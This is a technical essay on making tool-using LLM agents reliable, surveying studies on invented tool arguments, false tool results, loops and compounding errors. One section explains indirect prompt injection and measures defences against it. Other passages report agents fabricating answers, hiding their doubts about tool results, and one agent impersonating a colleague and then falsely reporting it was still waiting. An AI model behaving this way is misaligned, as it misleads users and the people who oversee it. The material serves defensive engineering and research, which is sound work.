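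An invented tool argument is harder to spot than an invented result because the tool did run and did return an empty result. The log shows a successful search, but an empty list of defects is good news only if the station exists.

Chethan asked 72 ordinary questions about six simulated businesses. When the model could write any text as an identifier, it invented one for 31 of the 72 questions (43%). When the tool's schema listed the permitted identifiers, it invented none. The comparison strongly favors the list, since the model without it had no way to learn that the bonding station was S4. Chethan's system also attaches facts about each station to the identifiers, but he acknowledges that a plain list would probably prevent most of the inventions.

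If the wrapper gets an unknown identifier anyway, it can reject the call and return the valid identifiers, so the model can try again with S4. A lookup tool for Wikipedia can't list every title in its schema, but it can return similar titles, as Yao's program does. Both tools have to distinguish an unknown name from a valid name with no results, for example by returning "there is no station BOND-1" for the first and "station S4 has no defect reports" for the second.

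Coding agents make many calls of this kind. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs of one agent and found that 43.9% included calls based on a false assumption about the environment. Most of these calls named a file, module or function that didn't exist. Some were small slips, such as importing "env" from a module that contained only "Env". These calls usually cause a visible error, so they mainly waste time. When the agent recovered, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens.

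The program StateMirror checks such assumptions before the wrapper runs the call, for example by looking for the file. Agents that received its warnings corrected about 95% of the bad calls. On 79 tasks, it reduced token use by 11.8%, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before.

Checking for existence cannot catch an argument that is valid but wrong. After the model had written the first call of a run, Gurram replaced one argument, for instance changing London to Manchester. When the changed call worked without an error, 71.0% of answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong argument and repeat the call. A wrapper could compare the arguments with the names in the user's question, but Gurram has not tested this properly.

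### Five defences in the order the wrapper applies them

The first two defences are for text-based loops. Native tool calling mostly makes them unnecessary, but the other three apply to both interfaces.

1. Set a stop sequence and test it with the model in use. The London example shows that it works, but none of these studies measured how much it lowers the rate of invention. It can also fail. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models didn't stop at "Observation", probably because of how they split text into tokens, so the developers switched to "Response". According to OpenAI's API reference, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini don't support stop sequences at all. Developers report the same error for GPT-5 in the forum post *React Agent with GPT-5* and for GPT-5.4 in *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences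 with the chat.completions api?* The first of these developers got GPT-5 to work by changing to native tool calling. A wrapper that has to keep the text format can cut the output at "Observation:" after it arrives, which wastes some tokens but removes the invented result.

2. Look for an action before looking for a final answer. The stop sequence alone isn't enough, because a model can go straight from an action to "Final Answer:" without writing "Observation:" in between. LangChain (2023) had the same parser rule as Gurram's wrapper until June of that year, when a contributor changed it to raise an error if the output contained both. The library's own test data included such outputs, so the contributor wondered whether accepting them had been intentional. LangChain's later ReAct parser and NVIDIA's *nat.agent.react_agent.output_parser* both have this error. Gurram's 462 runs show how much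 the old rule can matter, though nobody has measured the same agent before and after the change. Raising an error doesn't answer the user's question, so the wrapper should also ask the model again, or delete everything after the action and run it:

```
text = the model's output up to the first "Observation:"

if text contains an action:
    delete everything after the action
    run the action and add the real result to the prompt
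else if text contains a final answer:
    return the answer
else:
    ask the model for an action or a final answer
```

3. Turn unusable results into explicit errors. Ordinary code can detect a null, a placeholder such as [REDACTED] or a missing field, and replace the "ok" status with an error that explains what is missing. For tables, the tool should return the total number of rows along with the rows themselves, so that the wrapper can tell when some are missing. The evidence for this is good but indirect. Sethi and colleagues found no misleading answers after explicit errors, and fabrication fell by more than half when Kaynar and colleagues replaced partial data with a refusal. Sethi and colleagues propose converting hidden failures into explicit ones but leave the test for future work.

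4. Give the model a permitted way to decline. The status line also worked when Sethi and colleagues added it to the standard prompts of three frameworks, though less well than in their own prompt. Misleading answers fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's prompt and from 12.1% to 5.8% with that of smolagents. The line is also easy for the wrapper to read. Almost all answers marked "FAILED" were honest, while nearly half of the answers that left the line out were fabrications, so the wrapper should reject an answer without it. A general request for honesty is weaker. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value, which lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% but didn't help with partial data. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to report them.

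5. Check the answer against the log. If a question needs a tool and the log contains no successful call, the wrapper can reject the answer without reading it, which would have caught the inventions in Gurram's study. Comparing values is harder. Gurram's monitor withheld any answer containing a number that was in no tool result, and only 24% of the answers it withheld for this reason were wrong, although 56% of all answers were. One cause was that it treated the numbering of lists and parts of dates as facts. Kaynar and colleagues' program objects only if none of the main values appears in the log, recalculates simple totals and averages, and lets the agent revise its answer once. Together with a stronger model that advised the agent after errors and checked whether the answer addressed the question, this lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.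 For partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The $32,000 total would pass a comparison with the log, because it is the correct sum of the rows that the agent received.

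## Results that are wrong, empty or contain instructions

An answer that matches the log can still be wrong, because the tool may have returned something false. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) gives several reasons a tool's output may conflict with a model's memory. The tool's data may be out of date, the tool may return wrong information, or the model may have chosen the wrong tool or argument. These problems may not produce an error message, so the wrapper can't detect them the way it detects a missing field.

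### False results from three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often agents repeat false results. They gave 14 models three tools and altered only the part of each result that affected the answer:

- With web search, the agents answered 418 factual questions. They wrote their own queries, and another model rewrote the real search results to support a particular wrong answer.
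- With a sub-agent, which is a second model that reports on a document, they summarised 45 papers and novels. Each report contained one false headline claim. For example, the report on the paper that introduced the Transformer, a design built on attention, described it as using convolution.
- With a code executor, they solved 300 arithmetic problems. The wrapper ran their code, then changed every number in the output to between half and twice its real size. In half of the problems it also reversed the sign.

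The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contains the false content, counting only runs in which the agent received it. A high rate can be reasonable, because an agent that doesn't know the answer has no better source than the search result. The override rate is therefore the adoption rate on only the questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table shows averages across the 14 models, in percent.

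| Tool | Right without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

These figures are for plausible errors, such as answering a question about the German chancellor with Olaf Scholz, who used to hold the office. Yang and colleagues also tested invented answers, such as the name Teslan Fengrave, and unrelated ones, such as the number 11, which was the answer to a different question. Plausibility clearly matters, but agents still adopted the invented answers in 36.9% of runs and the unrelated ones in 12.6%.

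Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading false search results, several of them instead named Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but not orbit. The correct answer will never change, so the possibility of outdated knowledge doesn't justify the switch. Yet the override rate was almost the same for facts that never change (53.9%) as for facts that change quickly (56.1%).

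In arithmetic, the models detected some errors. They abandoned a right answer in 50.9% of cases when the false output had the correct sign, but in only 15.5% when the sign was reversed. GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4% of the plausible false outputs and Muse-Glimmer only 4.9%, although both solved about 93% of the problems without the tool.

Larger models did better on average, but still not well. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates between 49% and 59% and override rates between 33% and 40%. The sample is too small to rank the four models, and their makers have since released newer ones.

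The search test is harsher than ordinary web use in one respect, because every relevant result, including those from follow-up searches, supported the same falsehood. On the real web, an agent that reads a wrong page may also read a correct one and have a chance to notice that they disagree.

### Doubts that don't reach the user

Signs of doubt were common. Nearly all the models called the code executor more often when its output was false. Yang and colleagues could also read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. Of the arithmetic runs in which these models gave the false answer, 88% to 96% had reasoning that mentioned a conflict, and 64% to 73% had reasoning that included the correct value. The conflict figures are somewhat too high because they include remarks about rounding and formatting, so the presence of the correct value is stronger evidence of doubt.

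Only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content from search or code warned the user that something might be wrong. Muse-Glimmer gave most of these warnings, and excluding it, the share was 1.5%.

Yang and colleagues also trained a linear probe on three models' internal states after a tool result arrived. Among outputs the model accepted, the probe separated true from false with an AUROC above 0.99. As with the decision to call a tool, a model's internal state can contain useful information that doesn't affect what the model does. Using this information to add a correction to Qwen3-30B's internal state lowered adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy on false outputs from 23% to 29%, but two other models gained little or lost accuracy.

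Smaller models also fail to mention when a tool's result contradicts the answer they would give without it. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked a model which actor played Colonel Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. Without a tool, the model correctly named Harry Morgan. After a tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer, the model gave Stevenson's name in an otherwise identical sentence. Two people read 120 answers given after false results of this kind and found none that acknowledged a disagreement.

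### When following the tool is right

A developer adds a lookup tool to correct the model, so a model that always trusted its memory would make the tool useless. Suppose the tool is right with probability t and the model's memory with probability m, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds in favour of the tool are

t(1 − m) : m(1 − t).

With t = 0.95 and m = 0.55, these odds are more than 15 to 1 in favour of the tool, so the model should follow it. For the Laika question, m may be 0.99, and the odds are then about 5 to 1 in favour of memory. The right choice depends on how reliable the model's memory is for that question, and models are poor at judging this for facts.

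A correct but surprising result can also look like an error. If a model's training data ends in 2024, a result that correctly names the current German chancellor may contradict its memory as much as a false one would. The model can't tell from the contradiction alone whether the result or its memory is wrong, but it can look for other evidence, such as the date of the page or a second source.

*MemToC* measures how often models accept a false tool result and how often they reject a true one. Varlamov and colleagues recorded each model's answers from memory to 542 questions, then gave it true or false tool results. When memory was wrong and the result true, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed the result in 86% to 93% of cases. When memory was right and the result false, they kept the right answer in only 7% to 17% of cases. When both were wrong, they repeated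 the tool's answer in 78% to 86%. The models followed the tool at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong. Llama-3.3-70B kept right answers slightly more often, in 21% of cases.

Models can also give too little weight to a tool's evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took wrong answers that models had given from memory, put them back into the conversation as the model's earlier reply, and then supplied passages that contained the right answer. For Nemotron, a confident earlier reply lowered accuracy by 16.1 percentage points compared with the same passages alone. When the user insisted on the wrong answer instead, accuracy fell by 32.9 points.

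The remembered answer was in a different place in each study, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict *MemToC*. Varlamov and colleagues left it out of the prompt, so it existed only in the model's parameters. Pagadala and colleagues wrote it into the conversation, so it was text in the context, like the passages. This suggests that models strongly favor text in the context over memory, whichever is right. Asking a model to write down its guess before searching may also make it more likely to keep that guess, right or wrong, though neither study tested this.

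### Telling the model to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompt. "Compare" told the model to compare the result with its prior knowledge and the task before answering. "Verify" told it to check a conflicting result by making one more call to find independent evidence. "Disclose" told it to report the competing claims and explain which one it used.

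The table shows the average change for six models, in percentage points. Lower accuracy is worse when the results are true, but lower adoption is better when they are false.

| Instruction | Search: accuracy, true results | Search: adoption, false results | Sub-agent: accuracy, true results | Sub-agent: adoption, false results | Code: accuracy, true results | Code: adoption, false results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
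| Compare | −3.3 | −5.3 | −4.5 | −9.8 | +0.2 | −9.0 |
| Verify | −0.1 | −4.0 | +1.8 | −4.0 | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| Disclose | −0.9 | −2.9 | −1.8 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.6 |

An instruction that gains g points on false results and loses l points on true ones helps overall when the share of false results is greater than l / (g + l). For "Compare" with search, this threshold is 3.3 / 8.6, or 38%. Few search tools are wrong that often, so the instruction would normally do more harm than good. The real threshold is probably higher, because an agent that avoids the false answer may give another wrong one. For "Verify", the threshold is about 2%, and the instruction's loss on true results is too small to distinguish from zero.

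Most of the accuracy lost with "Compare" came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5% when the search results were true. In the tests with false results, it received the planted answer in about 90% of runs with the ordinary prompt but in only 49% with "Compare". The instruction probably made the model skip the search and answer from memory, and its answers from memory are right only 42% of the time.

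"Verify" is the best of the three, but adoption was still about 70% when the model had search. It might work better outside the test, where the second search can find a correct page. "Disclose" is hard to judge by adoption, since its purpose is to let the user see the disagreement.

Stronger instructions are riskier. Varlamov and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to trust its own knowledge whenever it was confident. When the tool returned false results, the model kept 32 percentage points more of its right answers, but it followed true results 9 points less often. Because its memory was right for only about 30% of the questions, the instruction preserved about 10 right answers per 100 questions when the tool was wrong and lost 6 to 9 when the tool was right. It would help overall only if at least 40% of the results were false. Another prompt, which told the model to point out any conflict and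 answer "UNKNOWN" if it couldn't tell which side was right, reduced how often it followed true results from 88% to 24%.

The tool can also label its results. Yang and colleagues attached a source or a reliability rating to each false search result and told the models to take it into account. Without labels, the adoption rate was 75.4%. Naming a source lowered it to between 71.1% and 72.4%, and Wikipedia and Reddit had almost the same effect. A "Low" reliability label lowered it to 70.3%, while "High" left it at 74.9%. When the prompt didn't mention the labels, they made no reliable difference. Even an accurate "Low" label is therefore a weak defence, and the search service would first have to identify which results are unreliable.

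For the Wikipedia template, a cautious addition would be:

```
If a result contradicts what you know, search once more with a
different query. If the sources still disagree, tell the user
what each of them says.
```

This combines "Verify" and "Disclose", which Yang and colleagues tested only separately. A developer should test it on false results and on questions whose correct answers are surprising.

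### Right answers abandoned after an empty search

Searches that find nothing are a frequent cause of *ReAct*'s errors on HotpotQA, and they can also make a model give up on an answer it remembers.

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, found cases in which Qwen3-8B answered a question correctly without tools but replied that it had insufficient information after its searches came back empty. They did not count these cases. Direct access to tools also lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 44.9% to 39.9%, a net loss of ten correct answers on 198 questions. They attribute the drop to search results that displaced correct knowledge. The same tools raised the model's score on GAIA, a set of tasks that need web pages and files, from 4.8% to 15.2%.

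In *MemToC*, when the tool reported that its service was unavailable, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answer in only 9% of the cases where it remembered it. Changing the error message to "permission denied" raised the share to 35%.

But where the model's memory was wrong, it declined to answer in 90% of cases after the first message and in only 54% after the second. Across the 540 questions, the second message produced about 40 more right answers and about 135 fewer refusals where the model's memory was wrong. Most of those refusals presumably became wrong answers, though the trade-off would be better for a model with a more accurate memory.

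Declining to answer is therefore often correct. Pagadala and colleagues took questions that models had got wrong from memory and gave the models passages that were on topic but didn't contain the answer. Gemma declined in 58% of these cases, compared with 9% when it had no passages, so the passages helped by making it drop wrong answers. Nemotron declined in fewer than 1%.

The wrapper can avoid part of this choice by separating temporary faults from cases where the information really is absent. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced the result of each agent's first tool call with an error such as a timeout. Accuracy fell by about 30 points on average across 21 models, although a correct second call would have earned full marks. One small model made no second call in 47% of its failures, and often suggested that the user try again later. After a timeout, the wrapper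 can repeat the call before showing the model anything.

When the search really has found nothing, the Wikipedia template already lets the model answer from memory and mark the answer as unconfirmed. That works for most questions, but not for a question about a child's dose of medicine.

### Why a web page can act as an instruction

False results lead to a wrong answer, and a returned page can also change what the agent does next. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which someone who can't address the model directly puts an instruction into data that the agent will later read. The agent may then follow the instruction while working on the user's harmless request.

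This is possible because the developer's instructions and the retrieved page reach the model as one stream of text. Formats such as harmony give a tool's text the lowest authority, but no separate part of the model treats that text purely as information. The model has to learn to do this in training, and it usually does, but not always.

A rule to ignore every instruction in a tool result wouldn't work. If a user asks an agent to install a program according to its manual, the agent has to follow the instructions in the manual. The agent must judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can word the text to make this hard to judge.

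The damage that instructions in a result can do depends on the agent's other tools. An assistant that can only read Wikipedia may give a bad answer or run a pointless search, but one that can also send email or make purchases could harm the user directly. Anthropic points out that every page, embedded document and advertisement a browser agent loads could contain such instructions, and that the agent can click, fill in forms and download files.

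### How well current defences work

*INFUSE* (2026) tested a range of models without defences and found that the planted instruction succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. The attacks also interfered with ordinary work, reducing GPT-4o-mini's task completion rate from 77.5% to 62.6%.

*NetInjectBench* (2026) compared defences for agents that manage computer networks. The table shows how often three models chose an unsafe action after reading planted text.

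| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% |
| A reminder of those duties in the prompt | 21.7% |
| Marking untrusted text as untrusted | 18.3% |
| A second model call that checks the material | 10.0% |
| A fixed list of permitted actions | 5.0% |

A few sentences in the prompt prevented most of the unsafe actions here, but about one in four remained. The fixed list did best because ordinary code enforces it, whatever the model has read. But it can also block a change that an administrator has approved, so it may not be the best choice for every system.

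Filters that look for suspicious text can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), one filter reduced successful attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but the model's success on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that *AutoDojo* generated to get around defences still succeeded against this filter in 8.2% of cases. Attacks also worked more often when the user left more decisions to the agent. A precise request therefore gives some protection, because an unrelated action is easier to notice.

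The newest models resist prompt injection much better. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without additional safeguards and in 0.5% with them. Anthropic reports that its next model, Opus 5, improved more on prompt-injection resistance than on any other agent safety test. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%.

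Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2%. New kinds of attack could succeed more often. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

Rates from different tests are hard to compare, partly because scoring mistakes can be large. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* scored the same runs in two ways. The rate was 21.7% when an attack counted as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's chosen tool, and 1.2% when the scoring program also checked what the agent had done with the tool. In another case, a fault removed 91% of the planted texts before the agent could read them, but they were still counted as tests, which would make any agent look safe. A developer who runs such a test should confirm from the log that the agent received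 the text, then check the arguments of its later calls.

The most dependable protection for a lookup agent is to give it few ways to do harm. The wrapper can limit the agent to read-only tools, and ask the user before any action that sends, buys or deletes something. Goodside's idea of having a second model call read the article can also help if that call has no tools, so that an instruction in the article reaches a model that can only return text. The wrapper should keep that text short, because the main model will read it.

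## Loops that do not end and errors that add up

A run can fail even if every lookup returns something true and harmless. The model may request the same thing repeatedly, or make a small mistake early and base the rest of the run on it.

### Requesting the same thing again

In ReAct's failed runs on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues noticed a frequent error specific to ReAct, in which the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and couldn't get out of the loop. Language models are prone to this because they continue text. Once the context contains the same thought, action and observation three times, a fourth copy is a plausible continuation, and each further copy makes the next one more plausible.

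Yao and colleagues suspected that these loops came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Some later observations fit this. In *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes a model with greedy decoding that kept calling one tool with the same parameters after getting the response. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model trying to solve a mechanical puzzle by choosing which joint to move repeated sequences of moves less often when its perception was noisy.

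Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurements in *DeLoop*. They count a step as a loop if the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result. Checking twice whether a download has finished is therefore not a loop if the answer has changed. In one run, Qwen3-8B had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for the next unvisited server three times and got the same position each time, because it had not marked that server as visited.

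Deleting the record of its latest call made Qwen3-8B more likely to repeat that call. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories and asked the model for its next action with and without the record. It repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and in 48.8% without it. A single record therefore works mainly as a reminder, and copies in the context presumably encourage more copies only after there are several.

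Greedy decoding doesn't seem to be the main cause either. At points where the agent had looped before, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 15.3% of samples when decoding with some randomness and in 15.6% when decoding greedily. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

Across six Qwen and Gemini models, an average of 59.5% of runs with loops failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without loops. Hard tasks probably cause both the loops and the failures, so the gap overstates the harm. Chen and colleagues also trained models to prefer the action that had eventually ended a loop. This cut the share of Qwen3-8B runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose by less than one percentage point. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the success rate rose by about seven points, so loops do cause some failures, at least in the larger models. Loops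 also waste many steps, since the trained Qwen3-8B needed 4.7 steps per task instead of 15.

Larger models loop less than smaller ones from the same family, according to *TIDE* (2026). But being good at choosing tools doesn't prevent loops. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), a model called Jev picked the right tool in all 200 test cases that required a single choice, but repeated steps in 51 of 100 cooking tasks in a longer test.

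### Retries without a limit

Sometimes the wrapper causes the repetition. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that nothing reliably stops, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. They analysed the code without running it, so the count covers loops that could repeat endlessly but doesn't measure how often they do.

One of these projects, LiteRAG, prompts a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and repeats the call with the same prompt. With greedy decoding, this will normally produce the same unreadable plan, and the program does not limit the number of attempts. With some randomness, a later attempt may succeed by chance.

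An assistant published by NVIDIA does slightly better. When the model returns an empty or malformed reply, the wrapper adds the message "Respond with a real output." and tries again. The prompt now differs from the previous one, but the message includes no details about what was wrong. This loop has no limit either, and each attempt makes the prompt longer.

A wrapper can also lose a call. Zhou and colleagues list a LangChain bug report in which a model's tool call contained malformed JSON, the data format for arguments, and the software silently dropped the call. In such a case, the log shows that the model decided to use a tool but the tool never ran, with no error to explain why.

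### Calls that the model never writes correctly

A model can also identify the call to make and fail to write it correctly. The Llama models that collapsed in the When2Tool experiment announced a tool call and then didn't produce a valid one. In *Incident Report*, another post on Google's forum, a user of Gemini's command-line agent describes the same problem. The model listed every argument in its reasoning, then sent the call with arguments missing. After a validation error, it acknowledged the mistake and repeated it on the next turn.

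The newest models are not always better at this. In *Better Models*, Armin Ronacher (2026) investigated why Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes wrote invalid calls to the file-editing tool of Pi, a coding agent. The models supplied the old and new text correctly but added a field the tool doesn't have, such as "requireUnique". Older Claude models didn't do this.

A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the failure, but when Ronacher continued one user's long session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's attempts failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the session history halved the rate. Strict mode, which prevents the model from writing fields outside the schema, eliminated the errors in his runs.

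Ronacher attributes the stray fields to Anthropic training these models in a wrapper like Claude Code, which accepts alternative names for arguments and silently removes unknown fields. Training would then do little to discourage a stray field, because the task still succeeds. This is plausible but hard to check from outside the company. His test covers one session and one tool, so 20% is not a general error rate.

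### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose each step of a run is right with probability p, the steps are independent, and nothing corrects a wrong one. All n steps are then right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, ten steps all succeed about 60% of the time, and with p = 0.99 about 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to s:

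n ≈ ln(s) / ln(p).

The last column of the table uses s = 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | Steps until the chance falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 36% | 8% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 693 |

Reducing the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% lets an agent run ten times longer, even though the improvement looks small on a test of single steps. This matters because real runs are long; the attempts at command-line tasks collected in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) average 33 steps.

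Neither assumption behind the formula holds, and results can be better or worse than it predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of 20 subtasks that require calls to online services. Among chains that at least one model completed, the success rate was 74%, 33 percentage points higher than the product of the success rates on the individual subtasks.

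Part of this gap may come from the test. Only some of the later subtasks depend on earlier ones, and the grader checks an earlier result only if something later needs it. Successful runs of 20 subtasks used a median of 14 calls, so the agents skipped work that the formula counts as necessary. Also, in 77% of the failed runs, the agent did the work correctly but then delivered a wrong or incomplete final answer.

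Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the model's earlier replies, it made more mistakes in later turns. Making the model larger didn't help. Models that reason before answering weren't affected by the wrong totals, which suggests that most current models have less of this problem.

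### Errors that produce a message

Agents can also correct their own errors, and even early ones could. In one session with Goodside's IPython prompt, GPT-3 used a library without importing it. When the error message appeared, GPT-3 added the import and ran the command again.

Many successful runs include this kind of recovery. For *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), researchers sorted successful runs on 36 command-line tasks by hand. The agent hit an error and repaired it in 39% to 44% of them, depending on how the model was trained. The formula would have counted those runs as failures.

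To include recovery, let r be the share of wrong steps that the agent repairs. The effective accuracy of a step is then

p + (1 − p)r.

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, this is 0.99. Repairing four out of five errors raises the success rate of a ten-step run from 60% to 90%, the same gain as cutting the model's error rate to a fifth. The calculation leaves out the extra steps that repairs take.

The value of r depends on whether the error is visible. A missing import produces a message that identifies the problem, but a search for *Metropolis* that returns the article on large cities produces no error, so the model has to notice the mistake from the text. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after a lot of trial and error, but did worse when no error prompted them to act.

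Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Every call had worked, so no error prompted the agent to stop.

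Agents often fail to use evidence even when it is visible. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the log contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The original mistake came at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Because the sample included only failed runs, the figures don't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

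### What a growing context hides

As the prompt grows, the question and the statement of limits make up a smaller part of it and are further from the text the model is writing. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving models a history without mistakes, and accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start. The models had to keep a running total, so the experiment doesn't directly show how often a model fails to follow a stated limit such as "you cannot open other websites".

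*ASIWorld* comes closer to that case. Its agents read the relevant documentation early in a run but overlooked some of its details much later. They kept better track of steps when the results included a progress counter, and tended to forget final steps without one. The counter puts a reminder in every new result, close to where the model writes. A wrapper could do the same with an important limit by repeating it after each tool result, which would add perhaps twenty tokens per step. Nobody seems to have tested this for statements of limits, but it fits the earlier finding that models followed a false cutoff better after restating it.

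Shortening the history can also make loops more common. When Chen and colleagues' wrapper summarised everything beyond 4,096 tokens, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with loops rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it rose to 64.7%. The wrapper kept the task and the six latest messages, but the model lost its record of earlier steps.

### Reading the log and choosing a remedy

Every loop needs a step limit, so the developer can start with that and add the other remedies when the log shows a need for them.

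| Remedy | What the log shows when it is needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Runs that go on much longer than any successful run | Ends some slow runs that would have succeeded |
| Detecting repeated calls | The same call and the same result several times | Can interrupt an agent that is still making progress |
| Informative error text | The same invalid request after each error, or a retry with no error in the prompt | A few more tokens, and work for the developer |
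| Trimming old results | Long prompts, and late steps that ignore the question or a limit | More repeated calls, and less reuse of cached text |
| Answer from memory | Runs that reach the limit without an answer | The answer has no source |

The step limit has to cover every call to the model, including retries after a parsing error. LangChain, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK all provide a step limit, but Hou and colleagues warn that a limit on an inner agent doesn't stop an outer loop that keeps restarting it. If the agent can run commands, the wrapper should also stop any processes the agent has started, because a limit on model calls wouldn't affect them. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) readily launched background processes with nothing to end them.

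The wrapper can detect repeats by storing each call with its result and comparing new ones against them, ignoring differences in spacing and argument order. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck after the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. A much stricter rule would stop some runs that would have succeeded. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Jev repeated steps in 159 tasks across three tests and still completed 24 of those tasks.

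Blocking repeated calls is not enough. When Chen and colleagues refused such calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B's success rate stayed at about 25%, and the model still issued a repeat call in 71.3% of tasks. Telling the model that it is repeating itself may not help much either, since *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes an agent whose reasoning already mentioned that it had clicked the same link repeatedly without effect. After a few repeats, the wrapper should probably switch to another model or end the search and ask for an answer.

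An error message should give the model what it needs to write a different request. For an unreadable plan, the message should include the parser's error and a short example of the correct format. When the small model in Zhou and colleagues' test did retry after a timeout and still failed, it had usually called the same tool with slightly changed arguments. A message that the arguments were fine and the service was down would discourage that. For malformed calls, strict mode is the better remedy where available, though Anthropic limits how complex the schemas can be. Silently deleting an unknown field also works, but the wrapper may then ignore a meaningful part of the request, such as an instruction to change only a unique match.

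When trimming, the wrapper should keep the question and the limits word for word, and replace each long result with one line that gives the call and what it returned. At points where Qwen3-8B had looped, it repeated the call in 17.6% of samples with this line, 15.3% with the full record and 43.3% with no record. The benefit was much smaller over whole runs, where summaries that listed past actions still led to loops 52% to 63% of the time, about as often as ordinary summaries. A lookup agent that reads short snippets may never need to trim anything if it has a context window of a million tokens.

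The last remedy is to answer from memory, as Yao and colleagues did when ReAct ran out of steps. The wrapper makes one more call without tools and asks the model to explain what it couldn't find, for example, "I found no source for the birthplace. From memory, it was Vienna." The wrapper should also record that the answer came from this call. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one agent team, a content filter had stopped the model directing the others. The wrapper then issued a final answer that no agent had written, and the people who later labelled the failures blamed another agent for most of them.
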